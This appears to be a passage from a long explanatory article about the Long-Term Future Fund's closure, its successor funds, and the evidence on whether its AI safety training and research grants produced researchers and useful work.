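Some readers of the April 2023 report sympathised with early-career people who did not want a small grant to tie them publicly to effective altruism. A manager replied that almost all grantees already belonged to that community or ones close to it, and that most who wanted privacy just didn't want their involvement widely known. One commenter proposed allowing anonymity for small grants and junior researchers but expecting more openness at around $200,000 a year. Most anonymous grants were for $30,000 or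 less, though the larger ones accounted for more of the money.

Zhang became slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants over the following year. He suspected that some grantees asked for privacy simply because disclosing a grant can be a nuisance, although another manager disagreed with his change of view. Anonymity makes training grants especially hard for outsiders to evaluate, because without a grantee's name they can't find out whether the training led to anything.

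### Closure and successors

Money was no longer the main worry when the managers announced the fund's closure on 11 August 2026. Parikh wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's farewell post that other funders now ran large programmes for technical safety and career changes, and that donors were working out how to use billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. He did not think that working more hours on assessing applications was the best way to help spend that money well. He argued that the field needed people who could notice important ideas others had missed, and that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop that judgement.

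The fund had relied on part-time managers because their main jobs kept them close to the work they were funding, but handling a steady flow of small grants requires dedicated staff. Parikh and his colleagues also felt they had more valuable things to do. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors can share assessments and fund projects together.

Parikh's other reason was that, to suit the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the wider movement, he was increasingly limiting which grants he would consider. EA Funds had by then merged with CEA, and the two had judged that shared strategy and greater stability were worth the risks of centralising decisions. Parikh found that some of the grants he was most excited about were legally complicated or risky for CEA's reputation. The fund had specialised in grants to individuals, which he gave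 as one example of legally complicated grants.

The managers decided to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to a new Transformative AI Fund at EA Funds. They retired the old name because they thought its reputation belonged to the people who had made the grants. The rounded sums in the two launch announcements are about $2 million for the Commons and $1 million for the new fund, closer to a two-to-one split.

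On Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank the projects they would support, and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow. If one donor would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. Individuals can apply, and the platform has imported recent applications to the Long-Term Future Fund where applicants agreed. Parikh and Habryka are both evaluators, so some of the same people are still judging these applications. Donors can now compare Parikh's and Habryka's views with those of other evaluators, but the platform does not require evaluators to publish their reasons. Decisions come in rounds every three months, so applicants know when to expect an answer but may wait longer for it.

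The Transformative AI Fund responds more directly to the old complaints. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and was hiring a full-time colleague to work mostly on grants, much as Kagan had recommended. EA Funds promised to accept applications at any time and to publish quarterly reports with overall figures and explanations of representative grants. The totals will include private grants, even those the fund does not list. The fund has not yet set a target for response times, and it warned that replies would be slower at first. Individuals can still apply, though the fund's founders most want to help people start organisations.

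Lightcone Commons was due to announce its first recommendations by 23 October 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund promised its first report before the end of the year. Neither appeared to be public by early December.

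## Did the grants produce researchers and useful research?

The Long-Term Future Fund closed without publishing a systematic study of what became of its grantees. The fullest count is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), in which Nuño Sempere, an outside researcher, rated 23 grants worth $803,650 from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

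Sempere briefly searched for each grantee on Google and on two forums popular in this community, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He then judged how the project had gone compared with what one could have expected. He left out five other grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
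| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. The success rate is 48% if the six grants with very little information are counted as failures, 65% (11 of 17) if they are excluded, and 74% (17 of 23) if all six succeeded. Some of them may have succeeded, because Sempere followed up on a few grantees who had left little trace online and found that some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

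Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is lower than his count of grants implies. The 11 successful grants received about 41% of the money, which is closer to his estimate. He found the rate disappointing at first, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. One reader wondered instead whether so many successes meant that the fund took too few risks. The ratings don't show whether the fund took enough risk, because a grant with modest goals could meet expectations by achieving little.

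Sempere's findings also provide little evidence about training in particular. He published only two of his assessments, to spare the other grantees, and neither concerned a training grant. One covered a $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's videos, whose average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. The other covered a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow, which survived and became financially independent. But he also observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better, which matters for beginners.

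### The evaluation that never appeared

The fund made most of its upskilling grants after the period Sempere covered. In 2023 a reader asked the managers what fraction of recipients were doing useful work several years later. One manager replied that the fund had little long-run data because it had only recently begun making these grants in large numbers. Quick internal checks suggested that the grants often helped people. The fund was planning retrospective evaluations, preferably with outside groups, and hoped to share figures within a few months.

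Those evaluations do not seem to have been published. The fund's farewell post, *Closing the LTFF*, contains no results from them. One commenter had suggested spending 2% of the fund's money on an outside evaluation. At $1 million a year, that would have provided $60,000 to assess three years of grants, which the commenter thought would pay a competent person for four to six months.

Giving What We Can, an outside organisation that advises donors, reviewed the fund and recommended it. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), its researchers praised the quality of the applicants and the basic selection process, but wanted the managers to record their reasoning better. They spent about ten working days on each organisation and concentrated on how it made decisions, so their findings are only indirect evidence that the grants produced good results.

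*Review of Past Grants* (Nicolae, 2024) examined a single grant of $100,000, made in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of switching off an AI system. The manager who assessed the grant replied under the review that he probably would not make it again, partly because it had produced nothing of high quality. He also noted that money had been unusually plentiful when he approved it.

The only figure for early-career grantees comes from a forum comment by Parikh, listed in *All of calebp's Comments + Replies*. In about September 2025, he spent no more than about 20 minutes looking up roughly 18 of them. At least 14 were doing work he considered clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or global catastrophic risks. He couldn't quickly find out what the other four were doing.

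Even if all four had left the field, 78% would have stayed, a high share. But Parikh was judging his own fund's grants by his own idea of relevant work, and he did not explain how he picked the 18 people. He thought the result should not change other people's views much.

### Would they have got there anyway?

A grantee's later job does not show that the grant led to it, because the managers chose people for ability and commitment, which employers also look for. One reader made a similar point to Parikh, arguing that the fund's grantees were the most persistent and accomplished of its applicants and so the least likely to drift away. Suppose 14 of 18 grantees now work in the field, but ten of those 14 would have got there without the money. The fund then changed four careers and perhaps sped up the other ten.

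A better test would have used the fund's own records to compare the later careers of applicants who scored just above and just below the funding bar. This would have given only a rough estimate of a grant's effect, because the groups were small and some rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

Without such a comparison, the best evidence comes from individual histories. Jay Bailey wrote about his upskilling grant soon after FTX collapsed. He had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years and had a computer science degree from a university ranked around 1,000th. His only experience of machine learning was half an online course. He proposed stipends of 50%, 75% and 100% of his salary as a contractor, and wasn't sure he would accept the lowest. The fund gave him 75%, plus money for tutors and computing.

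Bailey had hoped to do about 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20. He had expected to need a full course in linear algebra before programming neural networks, but advice from AI safety organisations persuaded him to learn the mathematics as he went. After a couple of months he moved from reinforcement learning to transformers, the type of network behind language models. The switch helped him get into MATS, where at least three others in his group were doctoral students at leading universities.

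He was already studying in his spare time before the grant, and he thought the money mainly helped him do all this much faster. His account ends before he looked for a job in the field, and at that point his fallback was to apply for another grant.

Gabriel Mukobi's case is similar. Zhang and colleagues reported that he finished his master's degree at Stanford three months early, published several papers and was admitted to four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to. The grant let him study instead of taking part-time jobs. He might well have earned the degree without it, though perhaps more slowly and with fewer papers.

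The link between money and result is easier to see in a $1,500 grant to Joshua Clymer, who had worked on AI safety outreach but never done a technical project in the field. He used the money to rent computer chips for experiments on whether a model that learns to follow instructions on easy tasks will also follow them on hard ones. Clymer and his co-authors found that it often does not, even when it could probably have answered correctly. They published a paper and a set of tests that other researchers can use.

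### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

The managers made a bigger claim for grantees who worked on sparse autoencoders, a way to find readable features inside a model. A language model's internal state while it processes text is a long list of numbers, and a single number usually helps represent many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild this list by adding together a few features from a large dictionary. Its training penalises it for rebuilding the list inaccurately and for using too many features at once. Researchers can often work out what a feature stands for by looking at the passages that activate it.

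Logan Smith received $40,000 for six months to build language-model tools for alignment researchers. Zhang and colleagues reported that the grant led to work on sparse autoencoders instead. They considered this work very similar to research that the AI company Anthropic later published, and believed that Anthropic had since hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on the method. Linch Zhang, who said he was no expert, thought the combined work of the independent researchers and Anthropic was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023.

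A senior AI safety researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed. The researcher thought that the two groups had published at around the same time, and that Anthropic's work was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on, while the independent work had not settled whether the method was worth pursuing. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted that he couldn't judge the technical question.

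If the critic is right, researchers would probably have taken up sparse autoencoders at about the same time without the fund, and the fund's main contribution was to train people whom Anthropic then hired. Zhang's account implies instead that a few modest stipends paid for research comparable to a well-funded company's. The fund's managers soon became stricter about interpretability grants because other funders and employers had moved into the area, and they credited their own grantees with helping to bring this about.

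### Results from MATS and BlueDot

Programmes that train people in groups have published more about their results. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024 and ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025. BlueDot Impact looked up everyone it had accepted onto its 2022 alignment course, using online profiles and a survey. More recently, it published a figure for its graduates on its website without giving a method or response rate.

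| Group | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's early-career grantees, 2025 | about 18 people | at least 14 in relevant work |
| MATS alumni, 2024 survey | 72 replies (46%) | 78% in alignment work |
| MATS alumni, 2025 survey | 123 replies, no response rate | roughly 50–80% or more at AI safety organisations |
| BlueDot's 2022 alignment course, checked in 2024 | all 342 people accepted | 36% working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 5% |
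| BlueDot graduates, November 2026 | not stated | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months |

The 2024 MATS survey leaves the share of alumni doing alignment work uncertain because only 46% replied. That response rate implies there were about 157 alumni, of whom 56 reported doing alignment work. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply did such work, to 90%, if all of them did.

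The 2025 survey is even harder to interpret. MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and advised readers to treat the results as an upper bound. The summary also doesn't match the table beside it, which shows 83 to 100% of each listed cohort at AI safety organisations. The same table shows at least half of each cohort at leading AI companies. In an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security.

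BlueDot's 36% is lower, but it includes people who never answered a survey. BlueDot also tried to estimate the effect of its course. Of the 105 people who had entered the field since starting the course, 85 had already wanted to work in it. The other 20 had not expressed that interest, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in all, which comes to roughly £7,500 for each of those 20.

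This cost is lower than the fund's median grant of $14,000 for study or a career change in 2022–23. But a part-time course doesn't cover living costs, and some of its students may have needed a grant afterwards.

The fund's results also overlap with those of MATS, because it helped pay for the programme and supported many people after they left it. Bergal named MATS among the grants she considered great, and none of the seven grantees on her list was a beginner studying alone. In the 2024 survey, 29% of respondents were doing independent alignment research, so some of the 78% who remained in the field may have been living on another grant. Whether that counts as success depends on what they produced or whether they later found a job.

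### Should funders pay people to work alone?

Zhang argued in the Long-Term Future Fund's *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* that the fund paid for work few others would support. For example, a new AI safety programme from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic funder, excluded research on catastrophic risks. Zhang estimated that $1 million would pay one person for about ten years, at around $100,000 a year. Split between training and research, it could support five to ten people learning or changing career and two to five full-time independent researchers.

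As evidence that this had worked, he suggested that readers search for the names of junior people they respected in the field together with the fund's name. This may turn up real successes, but it can't show how often the grants failed, because it leaves out grantees who disappeared from view.

Zhang also wanted some safety researchers to be independent of AI companies. Those companies employ a large share of technical safety researchers, and someone who hopes to work for one may hesitate to criticise it. He conceded that the fund was far too small to balance the companies' influence. The grantees who joined Anthropic show another limit, since researchers on a stipend can leave when a company makes them a better offer.

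One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another had found short-term grants too stressful. The fund's grants came without the peers and mentors that MATS provides. When MATS asked its alumni what had helped them, 82% said that their peers had provided at least a significant part of the programme's value, and 72% said the same of their mentors.

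In an online discussion of early-career grants, a researcher who had benefited from them argued that funders should be more selective. Many people in the researcher's MATS group had received grants to continue their work, and relatively little seemed to have come of them. Another participant replied that funders had never tested the idea properly, because someone looking for a new approach to alignment needs at least two years, little obligation to produce results and occasional guidance from an experienced researcher. The fund's stipends often lasted six months or a year. If short grants and isolation caused the poor results, being more selective would not fix them.

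Some critics worried that the grants might do harm. When asked, several managers said they could not strongly assure people that the fund would avoid supporting work that made things worse. Safety research can make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development. The fund worried about this with a $40,000 grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn their research on steering language models into an academic paper, because better steering could also make the models more commercially attractive. Zhang guessed that the grant was still the right decision.

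People trained in AI safety can also end up working on making AI more capable. Only one of the 72 respondents in the 2024 MATS survey was doing so, or three of 74 once MATS added two late replies. The survey generally classed people on safety teams at AI companies as working on alignment. Anyone who thinks joining such a company speeds up dangerous AI development would therefore count more of these careers as harmful.

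By 2026 some funders had begun to doubt that a shortage of trained people was still the main problem. EA Funds argued, when it announced the Transformative AI Fund, that the field had plenty of courses, fellowships and upskilling grants but too few organisations able to hire people and run projects. It wanted to make starting such organisations less risky, and said that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project goes ahead.

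In an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact, its founder, Dewi Erwan, argued instead that talent is the bottleneck and that only two or three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. BlueDot now offers career-transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000, far more than the Long-Term Future Fund usually paid. Both EA Funds, which is raising money for new projects, and BlueDot, which trains people, have an interest in the answer.

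The two shortages are also connected. New organisations need founders who know the field, and MATS says about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. For its autumn 2026 programme, MATS added a track for people who want to start organisations. If those people succeed, more beginners could learn in a job, with a manager and colleagues, instead of alone on a stipend.
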